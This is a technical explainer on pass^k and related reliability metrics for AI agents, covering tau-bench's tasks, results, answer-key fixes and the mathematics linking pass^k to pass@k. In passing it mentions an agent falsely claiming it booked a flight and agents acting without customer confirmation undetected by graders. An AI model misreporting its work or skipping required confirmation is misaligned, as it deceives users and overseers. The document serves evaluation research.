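# pass^k and other metrics that require an AI agent to succeed on every run

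## Single-run success rates and the requirement that every run succeed

pass^k, read "pass hat k", is a metric for AI agents that have to do the same job more than once. In the simplest case an evaluator gives the agent every task in a benchmark k times. A task counts only if all k attempts succeed, and the score is the share of tasks that count. The metric dates from 2024 and comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations.

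The more common score is the single-run success rate, the chance that one attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. An agent with a rate of 50% can be one that always completes the same half of its tasks and never the rest, or one that completes every task about half the time. This difference matters greatly to someone who wants to use the agent, and pass^k is one way to detect it.

### Agents, tasks and runs

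In this literature, an agent is a language model that acts over several steps by calling tools (to search a database, edit a file or issue a refund), exchanging messages with a person, or both. The harness is the software through which the model reads files and calls tools. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the model and harness as one unit because an evaluator can only test them together. The same model in a different harness therefore counts as a different agent for scoring.

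A task is a fixed assignment with a starting state and a criterion for success. Suppose a customer wants to move a flight to another day. The starting state is the airline's database before the conversation, and the criterion describes what the database should contain afterwards. A run (also called a trial, attempt or rollout) is one complete attempt at the task from that starting state. The evaluator resets the database between runs so that changes from one run don't carry over to the next.

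A grader, which may be a program or another language model, marks each run as a success or a failure. A grader that checks the final state can catch an agent that falsely claims success. In Anthropic's example, the agent writes that it has booked a flight, but the database holds no reservation. Graders can also wrongly fail a run. On a flight-booking task in the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the evaluation counted the run as a failure. All the metrics below use the grader's marks without correcting for such errors.

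Metrics such as pass^k also require each run to be marked as a success or a failure, so someone has to set the threshold for success. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark of office work at two simulated banks, records partial credit for each run but counts only runs with full credit as successes. A lower threshold would raise every score discussed here.

The same agent can get different results on the same task. A language model draws each next piece of text from a probability distribution, so an identical prompt can lead to different wording. These differences add up over many steps. For example, an agent that happens to search by surname instead of booking number gets a different list back, and everything it does afterwards builds on that list. When a second language model plays the customer, the customer's wording also varies from run to run.

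An agent's per-task success probability, p, is the chance that it succeeds on one run of a given task. Within one benchmark, p can vary widely between tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three short programming problems on which the same model has success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

### Three scores from the same runs

Take a benchmark of N tasks and write $p_i$ for the agent's success probability on task i. The three scores are then

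$$\text{pass}^1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

The single-run success rate for task $i$ is $p_i$. The chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, pass@k, is $1-(1-p_i)^k$, because $(1-p_i)^k$ is the chance that all $k$ runs fail. The chance that all $k$ runs succeed, pass^k, is $p_i^k$. When $k = 1$, pass@k and pass^k both equal the single-run success rate.

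Rupawalla states that multiplying probabilities in this way is valid only if the runs are independent and have the same success probability, with the task and the agent's configuration held fixed. The condition fails if the agent keeps notes from one run to the next or if the provider switches to a new version of the model halfway through.

A small invented example shows the three scores side by side. An agent for an online shop attempts four tasks, four times each.

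| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: change a delivery address | success | success | success | success | 4 |
| B: return one item | success | success | failure | success | 3 |
| C: exchange an item for another size | failure | failure | success | failure | 1 |
| D: cancel part of a split order | failure | failure | failure | failure | 0 |

Eight of the sixteen runs succeed, so pass^1 is 50%. Three of the four tasks have at least one success, so pass@4 is 75%. Only task A has four successes, so pass^4 is 25%.

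The gap between the pass@4 of 75% and the pass^4 of 25% comes entirely from tasks B and C, which the agent completes in some runs but not all. Both tasks count as successes under pass@4 and as failures under pass^4. Neither score shows that the agent succeeds at the return in three of four runs but at the exchange in only one. Only the tasks' single-run success rates show that difference, so it makes sense to publish pass^1 alongside pass@4 or pass^4.

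*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets the upper part of this distance, from pass@1 to pass@k, as solutions that an agent can produce but doesn't produce consistently. Developers may see such a gap as a reason to train the agent further, in the hope that it will succeed more often. The paper cautions that pass@k describes repeated runs of the current agent, and neither predicts nor limits what the agent could do after training.

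The percentages in the example are estimates based on only four runs. An agent with a 0.8 probability of success on the address change would still succeed four times in a row about 41% of the time, and an agent with a 0.2 probability of success on the split order would fail four times in a row just as often. An evaluator who has more runs than k, such as eight runs for an estimate of pass^4, uses a counting formula that averages over all possible groups of four runs. Anthropic advises that, with the strongest current models, no success in 100 runs most often means that the task or its grader is broken.

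### Why code generation adopted pass@k

pass@k is the older of the two metrics, and it came from a setting in which failed attempts cost very little. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that translates pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary language, into C++. The system received a set of test cases along with the pseudocode. It could compile a candidate program, run it on those tests, discard it if it failed and try another, until it reached a fixed number of trials. Kulal and colleagues measured the share of problems for which the system found an acceptable program within that budget, with further hidden tests as the final check. Trying repeatedly was simply how the system worked, and the metric described the working system.

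Chen and colleagues, who credit this earlier work for the metric, made pass@k prominent with Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python. They wrote 164 programming problems by hand, each with unit tests that call the finished function with known inputs and compare its output with the right answer. They drew 200 candidate programs from the model for each problem and reported pass@k for values of k up to 100. They reasoned that programmers also go through several versions and fix bugs along the way. Drawing many candidates and keeping one that passes the tests roughly approximates that process.

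They also explained that pass@k assumes an oracle that already knows the unit tests and picks the best of k candidates. An autocomplete tool has no such oracle, because no tests exist yet while the user is typing, and it should show only one completion. Chen and colleagues looked at substitutes for the oracle and found that choosing the candidate to which the model assigned the highest average probability works better than choosing at random.

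The choice of metric also affects how a developer sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the candidates more diverse, which helps when only one of a hundred has to be right. A team that tunes for pass@k may well end up with a less predictable system, which is harmless where tests filter the output.

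A customer-service agent handles a request in one conversation, during which it changes a booking or pays out money. The company can't hold ten conversations with the same customer and keep the best one, so every failed run reaches a customer.

For a single customer, the number that matters is p, the chance that one run of the request succeeds. pass^k matters to the company because other customers keep making the same request. Sierra's post announcing the benchmark, *τ-Bench*, describes pass^8 as the chance that the agent resolves eight cases of the same issue with different customers. If the agent handles a request correctly nine times in ten, the chance that ten customers in a row all get a correct result is about 35%, while pass@10, the chance that at least one of them does, is practically 100%.

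Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on agents, argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that pass@k is mostly the wrong measure for agents. He uses a six-sided die to show how the score rises with more attempts. The chance of at least one six is 17% with one throw and 84% with ten, though the die has not improved. The title overstates the case a little for coding agents whose work must pass a test suite before anyone uses it. Anthropic bases the choice on the product, with pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents where consistency is essential. In practice, the choice depends largely on whether something reliable can check an attempt before it takes effect, because pass@k assumes that a successful attempt can be selected.

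### Reading the notation

Pass^k raises each task's own success probability to the power k and then averages the results. Because the caret looks like an exponent, readers can easily mistake pass^k for the average score raised to the power k. In the shop example the average is 50%, and 0.5 to the fourth power is about 6%, but pass^4 is 25%.

Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate per run, whose chance of passing three runs is 0.75 cubed, or about 42%. Readers could mistakenly apply this calculation to a benchmark's average success rate, but it holds only for a single task or for a benchmark on which every task has the same rate. If the 75% is an average over three tasks that always succeed and one that never does, pass^3 is 75%. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a blog post, reads the name as "pass power k" and gives the formula as $(c/n)^k$, for c successes in n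 runs. This is a usable rough estimate for one task, but it gives the wrong answer when c and n are totals for a benchmark whose tasks have different success rates.

A caret or superscript is also easily lost in copying, and many readers expect "@" after "pass". Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, report τ-bench's result for OpenAI's model GPT-4o on retail tasks as 61% pass@1 and 25% "pass@8". The second figure is pass^8. The figures are impossible as labeled, because an agent cannot be less likely to succeed at least once in eight runs than in the first run alone. Only the label is wrong, since the same sentence correctly explains the figure as a nearly 75% chance of at least one failure, and the paper's formal definition of pass^k is right. But a reader who trusts the label would conclude that the agent fails three tasks in four however often it tries. A "pass@k" lower than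 the pass@1 for the same agent and tasks is worth checking for this error.

The same requirement appears under other names. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* uses "4/4 reliability" for what is pass^4 applied to exam-style questions, where a model is counted as solving a question only if it answers correctly in all four attempts.

Another mistake is to count the checks on a single run as separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that put the test cases of a single program into the pass@k formula as though they were separate attempts. A program that passes nine of its ten tests has failed, since success requires all ten. But if an evaluation treats the tests as ten attempts with nine successes, any two of them include at least one success, so the formula gives a "pass@2" of 100% for a program that doesn't work. Agent evaluations can make the same error, because one grader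 may make a dozen checks on a single run. Those checks together count as one success or one failure, because k is the number of runs.

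## The customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k

Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, released τ-bench in June 2024. The Greek letter tau is short for "tool-agent-user", and in each task an agent with a set of tools talks to a user who wants something done. In the original version, the agent works for either a fictional online shop (115 tasks) or a fictional airline (50 tasks). The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

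### One task from start to finish

In one of the shop's tasks, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. If the shop can do the return or the exchange but not both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. A language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, plays her. Its instruction contains her zip code, her wishes and a description of her as in debt, sad and very brief.

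The agent knows none of this at the start. It has the shop's written policy and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. It can read the database only through these tools. The simulated customer doesn't see the tool calls, so she learns what the agent finds out only if it tells her.

In a successful run, the agent might ask who she is and find her account by name and zip code. It looks up the order and sees that the bottle cost $54.04. It then searches the shop's other pet beds and office chairs, picks the cheapest of each and works out that the exchange would save $41.64. The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, but not both, so the agent tells her both amounts. She chooses the return and confirms it. The agent then calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and her credit card.

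The conversation ends when the simulated customer signals that she has finished, or when the agent reaches a limit of 30 actions. A program then grades the run with two checks. It compares the final database with the one that the correct return would have produced, and it searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

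An agent that returns the bottle but mentions only one of the two amounts gets 0, the same as an agent that does nothing. The agent can otherwise phrase its messages however it likes and look up any number of records.

The grader has a known gap. If an agent issues the return without waiting for the customer's confirmation, it breaks the policy, but the database ends up the same and the run counts as a success. In τ-bench, pass^k therefore measures how reliably an agent gets to the right outcome, and is weaker evidence that the agent follows the rules.

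### Why each task needs one correct ending

The grader compares the database with a single stored answer, so each task must have only one right outcome. If Davis's instruction left out her wish to save as much as possible, the simulated customer would choose the return in some runs and the exchange in others. An agent that did what she asked every time would still fail whenever she chose the exchange.

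If she chose each option half the time, the flawless agent would have a pass^1 of 50% on this task and a pass^8 of 0.4%. Anyone looking at the pass^8 would conclude that the agent is erratic, when the ambiguous instruction caused the failures. Ambiguity in a task lowers pass^k much more than it lowers a single-run success rate.

The designers wrote an instruction, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the conversation and rewrote the instruction, repeating this until they could find no more ambiguities. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected all the tasks on which it rarely or never succeeded.

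Searching for low success rates is a good way to find broken tasks, but it can miss mildly ambiguous ones. If the simulated customer picks the "wrong" option in one run out of five, a strong agent still succeeds about 80% of the time, so the task would not stand out, even though the best possible pass^8 on it is about 17%.

### The 2024 results

The designers tested twelve models, with at least three runs per task for the main comparison. They set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1 so that the customer's wording would vary between runs.

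OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest single-run success rates, at 61.2% in retail and 35.2% in airline. GPT-4 Turbo was close behind at 57.7% and 32.4%. Claude 3 Opus nearly matched GPT-4o in airline (34.7%) but scored much lower in retail (44.2%). GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20.0% in retail and 10.8% in airline.

The designers also plotted pass^k in retail for five of the models, with k up to 32. GPT-4o's pass^8 was below 25%. It was still well above 2%, which is its average success rate of 61.2% raised to the eighth power, because the success probability differs between tasks.

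These two figures show that GPT-4o was inconsistent and sometimes failed tasks it could do. Its pass@8 can't have been lower than its single-run rate, so in a typical set of eight runs it succeeded at least once on 61% or more of the tasks. It succeeded all eight times on fewer than 25%, so on more than a third of the retail tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

To see what went wrong, the designers took one GPT-4o run of each of the 115 retail tasks. Forty had failed. Four of those failures came from a typo or an ambiguity in the customer's instruction, which the designers then fixed. Sierra sorted the other 36 into four groups:

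| What went wrong | Failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool, wrong details | 12 (33.3%) | The customer wants a less bright lamp, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent picks the wrong one |
| Wrong or missing information | 8 (22.2%) | The customer asks for a tracking number and doesn't get it |
| Wrong decision under the policy | 9 (25.0%) | The agent exchanges one of two items, although the policy permits only one exchange per order, so the other item is stuck |
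| Request only partly done | 7 (19.4%) | The customer wants a wrong address fixed in all her orders, and the agent stops after checking one |

More than half of these failures were errors in finding or reporting facts. But the sample has only one run per task, so it can't separate the tasks GPT-4o never managed from those it would have completed on another attempt. Comparing failed and successful runs of the same task would help explain the drop from 61% to under 25%.

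When the designers removed the written policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its single-run success rate fell by 22.4 percentage points on airline tasks but only 4.4 on retail tasks. The retail rules are close to common sense, so an agent can complete most of the same tasks without reading them. The well-known pass^8 figure comes from retail, so it probably reflects consistency in careful lookup and bookkeeping more than in obeying unusual rules.

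### τ²-bench and the customer's phone

In τ-bench, the customer can only talk to the agent. A technical support agent often has to get the customer to do something, such as restart a phone, and can't see whether they did it properly. Sierra added this situation in June 2025 with τ²-bench, which keeps the shop and the airline and adds a telecom company.

In one telecom task, John Smith's phone shows no service. Before the conversation, a program switches the phone to airplane mode and dislodges its SIM card. The agent can look up Smith's account but has no access to the phone. The simulated customer has access through 30 tools, half of which change the phone's state, but his instructions are to use a tool only when the agent asks. The agent has to get him to turn off airplane mode, learn from him that there is still no signal, and then identify the SIM card as the remaining problem.

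The designers built these tasks from small parts. Each part has a function that causes a fault, one or more that repair it, and one that checks the result. They combined the parts into 2,285 tasks and selected 114 with a balanced spread of difficulty. A program confirmed that the full set of repairs solves each task and that no incomplete set does. The grader checks only whether the phone works at the end, for example whether it has a connection, so grading depends less on the wording of the customer's instruction than it does in the shop's tasks.

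Sierra tested four models with four runs per task, which allows pass^k to be calculated up to k = 4. The temperature was 0 throughout. The simulated customer varies less than in 2024, so the new curves aren't directly comparable with the old ones, even for the shop and airline tasks.

GPT-4.1 had a single-run success rate of 74% in retail, 56% in airline and 34% in telecom. On the telecom tasks, o4-mini reached 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Part of the difficulty was that the agent had to work through a customer. When the agent had all the tools and no customer to guide, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher and o4-mini's was 25 higher.

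The pass^k results appear only as curves, without printed values, but they show why the metric is useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about the same single-run success rate in telecom as in airline, but its score fell faster in telecom as k increased. Averages alone would have made the two jobs look equally hard for the model, even though it was less consistent in telecom.

The paper gives no reason for choosing k = 4, and cost is an unlikely one. Running every task in all three domains once cost about $40 with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer, so eight runs would have cost roughly $320. The paper's summary of the older benchmark also wrongly describes pass^k as "the fraction of k independent runs that succeed", which is the single-run success rate.

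Human reviewers also checked how well GPT-4.1 played the customer, since a mistake by the simulated customer can make a run fail even if the agent did nothing wrong. They found mistakes serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% in retail and 6% in telecom. Sierra attributes the lower telecom figure to the phone tools, which base the customer's answers on the phone's actual state.

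### Correcting the answer keys

For τ²-bench, Sierra had also reviewed the old retail and airline tasks. Reviewers read a simulated conversation for each task and looked for instructions with too little or too much detail, and for tasks with more than one valid solution. They missed many faults. A team at Amazon audited the tasks again under the name τ²-Bench Verified, and people at Anthropic and elsewhere sent in further corrections. Sierra merged these into τ³-bench, which came out on 18 March 2026, according to Barres, τ²-bench's lead author.

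Sierra reported fixes to 27 of the 50 airline tasks and 26 of the retail tasks. In some, the answer key required an action that the policy forbids. Others involved a payment method the customer didn't have, or exchanging an item for an identical one. Some customers had unclear preferences, or no instructions for what to do if a search found nothing suitable. *tau3 bench*, a documentation page for the EvalScope evaluation toolkit, lists a total of more than 75 fixes, including those to the banking tasks.

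The effect was large on the airline tasks, where single-run success rates rose by about 14 to 20 percentage points among the models Sierra reran. In retail, the change ranged from a slight fall to a rise of about 5.5 points.

Researchers at Princeton University, who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, instead removed the faulty tasks. In *Benchmark*, their page on the original airline set, they count 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems. In *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)*, the eleven agents with the best safety scores have accuracies between 32% and 59%. In *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which uses only the 26 remaining tasks, the eleven with the best safety scores have accuracies between 45% and 83%. The two groups may not contain exactly the same agents, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the faulty tasks lowered scores considerably.

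If a task's answer key contradicts the policy, an agent that follows the policy fails every run, which lowers pass^1 and pass^8 by the same amount. An ambiguous instruction lowers pass^8 more than pass^1, because the agent fails some runs and passes others. The published changes in pass^1 don't separate the effects of these two faults.

GPT-4o's 2024 results come from the uncorrected tasks. Its 35.2% on the airline tasks is not very informative, because about half of those tasks had flaws. The retail result is more reliable, because correcting those tasks barely changed other models' scores. Still, any remaining ambiguity would have lowered GPT-4o's pass^8 more than its pass^1, so the true drop from pass^1 to pass^8 was probably somewhat smaller than the published one.

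### Banking and voice

τ³-bench also added harder work. In the shop and the airline, the agent has the whole policy in its prompt. At the new simulated bank it has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and Sierra says that a task draws on 18.6 of them on average. In Sierra's example of a disputed card payment, the agent first has to find the right procedure. It must then block the card, file the dispute and credit the customer provisionally, in that sequence. Some of the tools it needs appear only in the documents.

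The best model at release, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, succeeded on about 25% of the 97 banking tasks. When Sierra gave the agent exactly the documents it needed, the success rate rose only to 40%, so most of the failures must have come after the search, when the agent had to understand and apply the rules.

According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, the voice version uses the 278 existing customer-service tasks, but the customer interrupts and speaks aloud, sometimes with an accent or over a bad line. Text agents that reason before answering completed about 85% of these tasks, and text agents without reasoning completed about 54%. Voice agents completed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% under realistic conditions. If the agent mishears one letter of a name or an email address, it can't identify the customer, and the rest of the call fails too. These figures date quickly. In May 2026 Barres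 wrote that in about eight months, voice agents had closed most of the gap to text models without reasoning.

All of these are single-run success rates. Sierra mentions in its τ³-bench announcement that some models with lower scores on the banking tasks are much more consistent across repeated runs than higher-scoring models. That would be a strong argument for publishing pass^k next to the averages, but Sierra doesn't name the models or give their figures there.

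### What developers publish

According to Sierra, Anthropic's model cards for its Claude models discuss pass^k as a measure of consistency. This doesn't show that developers routinely report pass^k with their τ-bench results, and public comparisons mostly use single-run averages.

In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, listed 23 models with one score each. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 91.9%, and the average was 75.2%. The developers reported all 23 scores, and nobody had verified any of them. Some developers may have published more results than the one the site copied.

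The Princeton leaderboard is independent of the developers, but its main figure is also an average. Where an agent has several runs, *TAU-bench Retail* gives the lowest and highest accuracy among them. A narrow range does not necessarily mean that the agent completed the same tasks each time. An agent that completes six out of ten tasks in each of two runs has a range of zero, but it may have completed as few as two of the tasks both times, so its pass^2 could be anything from 20% to 60%. The Princeton team has also paused updates to the airline table, and in December 2025 it removed one type of agent from *TAU-bench Airline* because the worked examples in the agent's prompt included tasks from the test.

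The official leaderboard does more to solve the problem. In the post introducing it, *𝜏-Bench leaderboard*, Sierra complained that developers rarely share their prompts, settings and computing budgets. Leaderboard entries link to this information, and an entry counts as verified only if it comes with complete recordings of the conversations. If these include several runs per task, anyone can calculate pass^k for k up to the number of runs, even if the developer didn't. The example command for the current software runs each task four times, which is enough for pass^4 but not for the pass^8 that made the original benchmark known.

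Without those recordings, even a high average doesn't show how often an agent would succeed on every run. If Claude Opus 4.6's 91.9% is a single-run success rate, its pass^8 could be anywhere from 51% to 91.9%, depending on how its failures are spread over the tasks.

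## How the score falls as k grows

pass^k is the average across tasks of the agent's success probability raised to the power k, so it lies between the single-run success rate raised to the power k and the single-run success rate itself. Claude Opus 4.6 has a single-run success rate of 91.9%, so its pass^8 must lie between 51% and 91.9%. The exact value depends on how much the agent's success probability differs from task to task.

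### From one task to a whole benchmark

Since pass^k is the average of $p^k$ over the tasks, adding one more run lowers it by

$$\text{pass}^k - \text{pass}^{k+1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}(1-p_i)$$

The drop from pass^k to pass^(k+1) is the average, across tasks, of the chance that the agent succeeds k times on a task and then fails. That chance can't be negative, so pass^k never rises as k grows. Tasks that the agent always or never completes add nothing to the drop.

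As k grows, different tasks cause the drop in the score. The score drops most on tasks with p = 0.5 when k goes from 1 to 2, and on tasks with p = 7/8 when k goes from 7 to 8. By k = 7, the agent has less than a 1% chance of succeeding on every run of a task with p = 0.5, so that task's score can hardly fall further. The right-hand side of a long curve therefore mostly reflects tasks on which the agent rarely fails.

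As k grows, $p^k$ shrinks towards zero for tasks with p below 1 and stays at 1 for tasks with p = 1, so pass^k tends to the share of tasks with p = 1. This can take a very large k, so a curve that looks flat at k = 8 may still fall a long way. For example, a task with p = 0.999 has a 99.2% chance of eight successes in a row, but only a 37% chance of a thousand.

The floor is easiest to see for two runs. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, a measure of spread that is never negative:

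$$\text{pass}^2 = (\text{pass}^1)^2 + \text{Var}(p)$$

For larger k, write m for pass^1 and picture $p^k$ plotted against p. The plot bends upward, so it never dips below the straight line that touches it at p = m:

$$p^k \ge m^k + k\,m^{k-1}(p-m)$$

Averaging both sides over the tasks removes the last term, because the deviations from the mean cancel. This leaves pass^k ≥ $m^k$, a case of Jensen's inequality. For k ≥ 2, the two sides are equal only if every task has the same p. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) uses the gap between the two sides as a sign of hidden differences between tasks.

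Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, writes that pass^k equals (pass^1)^k if the runs are independent, and attributes deviations to coupling between runs. This is correct for a single task, the case his definition covers. When pass^k is averaged over a benchmark, differences in success rate between tasks also raise it above (pass^1)^k, even if the runs are independent.

His own results on travel tasks are slightly below the floor. The single-run rate is 87.5%, which gives a floor of 76.6% when squared, but the reported pass^2 is 75.0%. If runs are independent, the true pass^2 can't be below the floor, but an estimate from two runs per task can be.

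### Two agents with the same single-run rate

Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of single runs. Agent A has a success probability of p = 0.6 on every task. Agent B always completes the same 60% of tasks and never completes the rest.

| k | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 60% |
| 4 | 13% | 60% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 60% |

Agents A and B would score the same in an evaluation with one run per task. B scores far higher on pass^8, but it fails 40% of the tasks however often it tries, so its pass@8 is 60%. A is unreliable on every task but can do all of them, so its pass@8 is 99.9%.

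*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses the same two extremes as reference points for pairs of runs. Any agent with a 60% single-run success rate has a curve between A's and B's.

### What GPT-4o's two retail figures imply

On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 61.2% and a pass^8 just under 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, the lowest value possible with that pass^1. Its chance of success must therefore have differed widely between tasks.

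This inference assumes that the runs were independent. If runs launched together share something that affects the result, such as an overloaded server, successes cluster and the all-success rate rises even if the tasks don't differ. Zhao treats this as a serious possibility in agent evaluations and, where the data allow it, compares only runs from different batches.

The pass^8 score of under 25% also limits how many retail tasks GPT-4o could do reliably. The share of tasks with p = 1 can't exceed pass^k for any k, so GPT-4o was perfectly reliable on fewer than a quarter of them. A task with p of at least 0.95 has at least a $0.95^8$, or 66%, chance of passing all eight runs. At most 38% of the tasks can have been that reliable, because a larger share would have put pass^8 above 25%.

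### One point on the curve doesn't fix its shape

Many different agents could produce GPT-4o's two figures. The three profiles below are illustrations chosen to match them, not measurements of GPT-4o.

In the first, p follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, a = 0.857 and b = 0.543, spread the tasks over the whole range, with about a quarter of them above p = 0.9. For this family,

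$$\text{pass}^k = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{a+j}{a+b+j}$$

so pass^1 is 0.857/1.4, or 61%, and pass^2 is that figure times 1.857/2.4, or 47%. In the second profile, the agent always completes 25% of the tasks and has p = 0.483 on the other 75%. In the third, it never completes 30.5% of the tasks and has p = 0.88 on the other 69.5%.

| k | Beta distribution | 25% at p = 1, 75% at p = 0.483 | 30.5% at p = 0, 69.5% at p = 0.88 |
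|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 47% | 42% | 54% |
| 4 | 35% | 29% | 42% |
| 8 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 16 | 17% | 25% | 9% |
| 32 | 12% | 25% | 1% |

The second agent's curve has stopped falling by k = 8, because only the tasks it has mastered still add to the score. The third agent has mastered none, so its curve keeps falling almost to zero. The beta curve also keeps falling, but slowly, losing roughly 30% of its value each time k doubles.

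The agents also differ at small k. The chance that two runs of the same task end differently is 2(pass^1 − pass^2), which is 28% for the beta profile, 37% for the second agent and 15% for the third. A company that tests each request twice would get different outcomes more than twice as often with the second agent as with the third, although both have the same pass^1 and pass^8.

The second and third profiles give the extreme values of pass^2. If pass^1 is 61% and pass^8 is 25%, pass^2 must be between about 42% and 54%. By the variance formula, the lower limit means that the standard deviation of p across tasks is at least 22 percentage points, so GPT-4o's success probabilities differed a lot even under the profile with the least spread. We can't tell from these two figures whether the curve would have leveled off after k = 8.

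### Why the curve flattens

Curves of pass^k usually fall steeply at first and then more slowly. The ratio of one value to the previous one shows why:

$$\frac{\text{pass}^{k+1}}{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\sum_i p_i^{\,k}\,p_i}{\sum_i p_i^{\,k}}$$

The ratio of pass^(k+1) to pass^k is an average of the tasks' success rates p, in which each task has the weight $p^k$. It is also the chance that the next run succeeds, given that the agent has just succeeded k times on a task picked at random. As k grows, the weight moves towards the tasks with high p, so the ratio rises.

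Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy, with a success probability of p = 0.9 per run, and half are hard, with p = 0.1. The first run on a randomly chosen task succeeds half the time. After one success, the chance that the task is easy is 90%, so the next run succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two successes, the task is almost certainly easy, and the next run succeeds 89% of the time. This probability is the ratio of pass^(k+1) to pass^k, and it approaches 0.9 as k grows but never exceeds it.

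For any set of tasks, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same result:

$$(\text{pass}^{k+1})^2 \le \text{pass}^k \times \text{pass}^{k+2}$$

The ratio stays constant only if all the tasks with p above zero have the same p, as with agents A and B above.

Each task's p is the same on the tenth run as on the first, so the agent doesn't become more reliable as the evaluation goes on. Only the set of tasks with an unbroken series of successes changes. Demographers see the same effect in mortality data, where frail people die earlier, so a group's death rate can fall over time even if no individual's risk does. Zhao applies that literature to agents and warns against reading a declining failure rate in pooled data as a property of individual tasks.

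Because the ratio rises with k, you can also use it to estimate limits on the score at the next k. If pass^3 is 40% and pass^4 is 35%, the ratio is 0.875, so pass^5 should be at least 0.875 × 35%, or about 31%. It can't be higher than 35%. These limits hold for the true values, but estimates from a few runs can fall outside them.

### How pass^k and pass@k determine each other

For three runs of one task, the chance of at least one success is

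$$1-(1-p)^3 = 3p - 3p^2 + p^3$$

Averaging each term over the tasks gives

$$\text{pass@}3 = 3\,\text{pass}^1 - 3\,\text{pass}^2 + \text{pass}^3$$

The general version has binomial coefficients and alternating signs:

$$\text{pass@}k = \sum_{j=1}^{k}(-1)^{j+1}\binom{k}{j}\,\text{pass}^j$$

The formula also works with the two metrics swapped, so all the pass^k values up to a given k determine all the pass@k values up to the same k, and vice versa.

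*ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimization problems, has data on which to check the formula. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with Claude Code as its harness, attempted 107 tasks three times each. The paper reports the average, pass@3 and pass^3 for each level of difficulty. The identity supplies the missing pass^2:

| Tasks | pass^1 | pass^2 (calculated) | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
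| Easy (32) | 39.6% | 28.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| Medium (41) | 28.5% | 18.7% | 14.6% | 43.9% |
| Hard (34) | 13.7% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 32.4% |

The counts confirm the result for the easy tasks. A single-run rate of 39.6% means 38 successes in 96 runs, with three runs on each of 32 tasks. Seven tasks succeeded in all three runs, for 21 successes. Another eleven tasks succeeded at least once and shared the remaining 17 successes, so six of them succeeded twice and five once. For a task with two successes, only one of the three possible pairs of runs has a success in both. pass^2 is therefore (7 + 6/3)/32, or 28.1%.

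The ratios also rise at each difficulty level. On easy tasks, pass^2 is 71% of pass^1, and pass^3 is 78% of pass^2. On hard tasks, the ratios are 29% and 75%, although the 75% is based on only two tasks.

The conversion becomes hard to use on published figures when k is larger. For k = 8, the formula multiplies pass^4 by 70, so a rounding error of half a percentage point in pass^4 can shift the calculated pass@8 by 35 points. Calculating both metrics from the original successes and failures is much safer.

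For two runs, the identity is simply

$$\text{pass@}2 + \text{pass}^2 = 2\,\text{pass}^1$$

If two agents have the same single-run rate and one has a higher pass^2, its pass@2 is lower by the same amount. Both agents succeed equally often on average, but the successes of the one with the higher pass^2 are concentrated in fewer tasks.

*The Retry Tax* (2026) calculates how much this concentration costs a user who can check the result and try again. On the benchmark with half the tasks at p = 0.9 and half at p = 0.1, two attempts complete 59% of the tasks. If every task has p = 0.5, they complete 75%. In both cases half the tasks need a second attempt, so the user pays for an average of 1.5 attempts per task. Per completed task, the user pays for 2.5 attempts in the first case and 2 in the second, because most retries in the first case go to tasks that the agent will probably fail again.

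### Eight customers in a row

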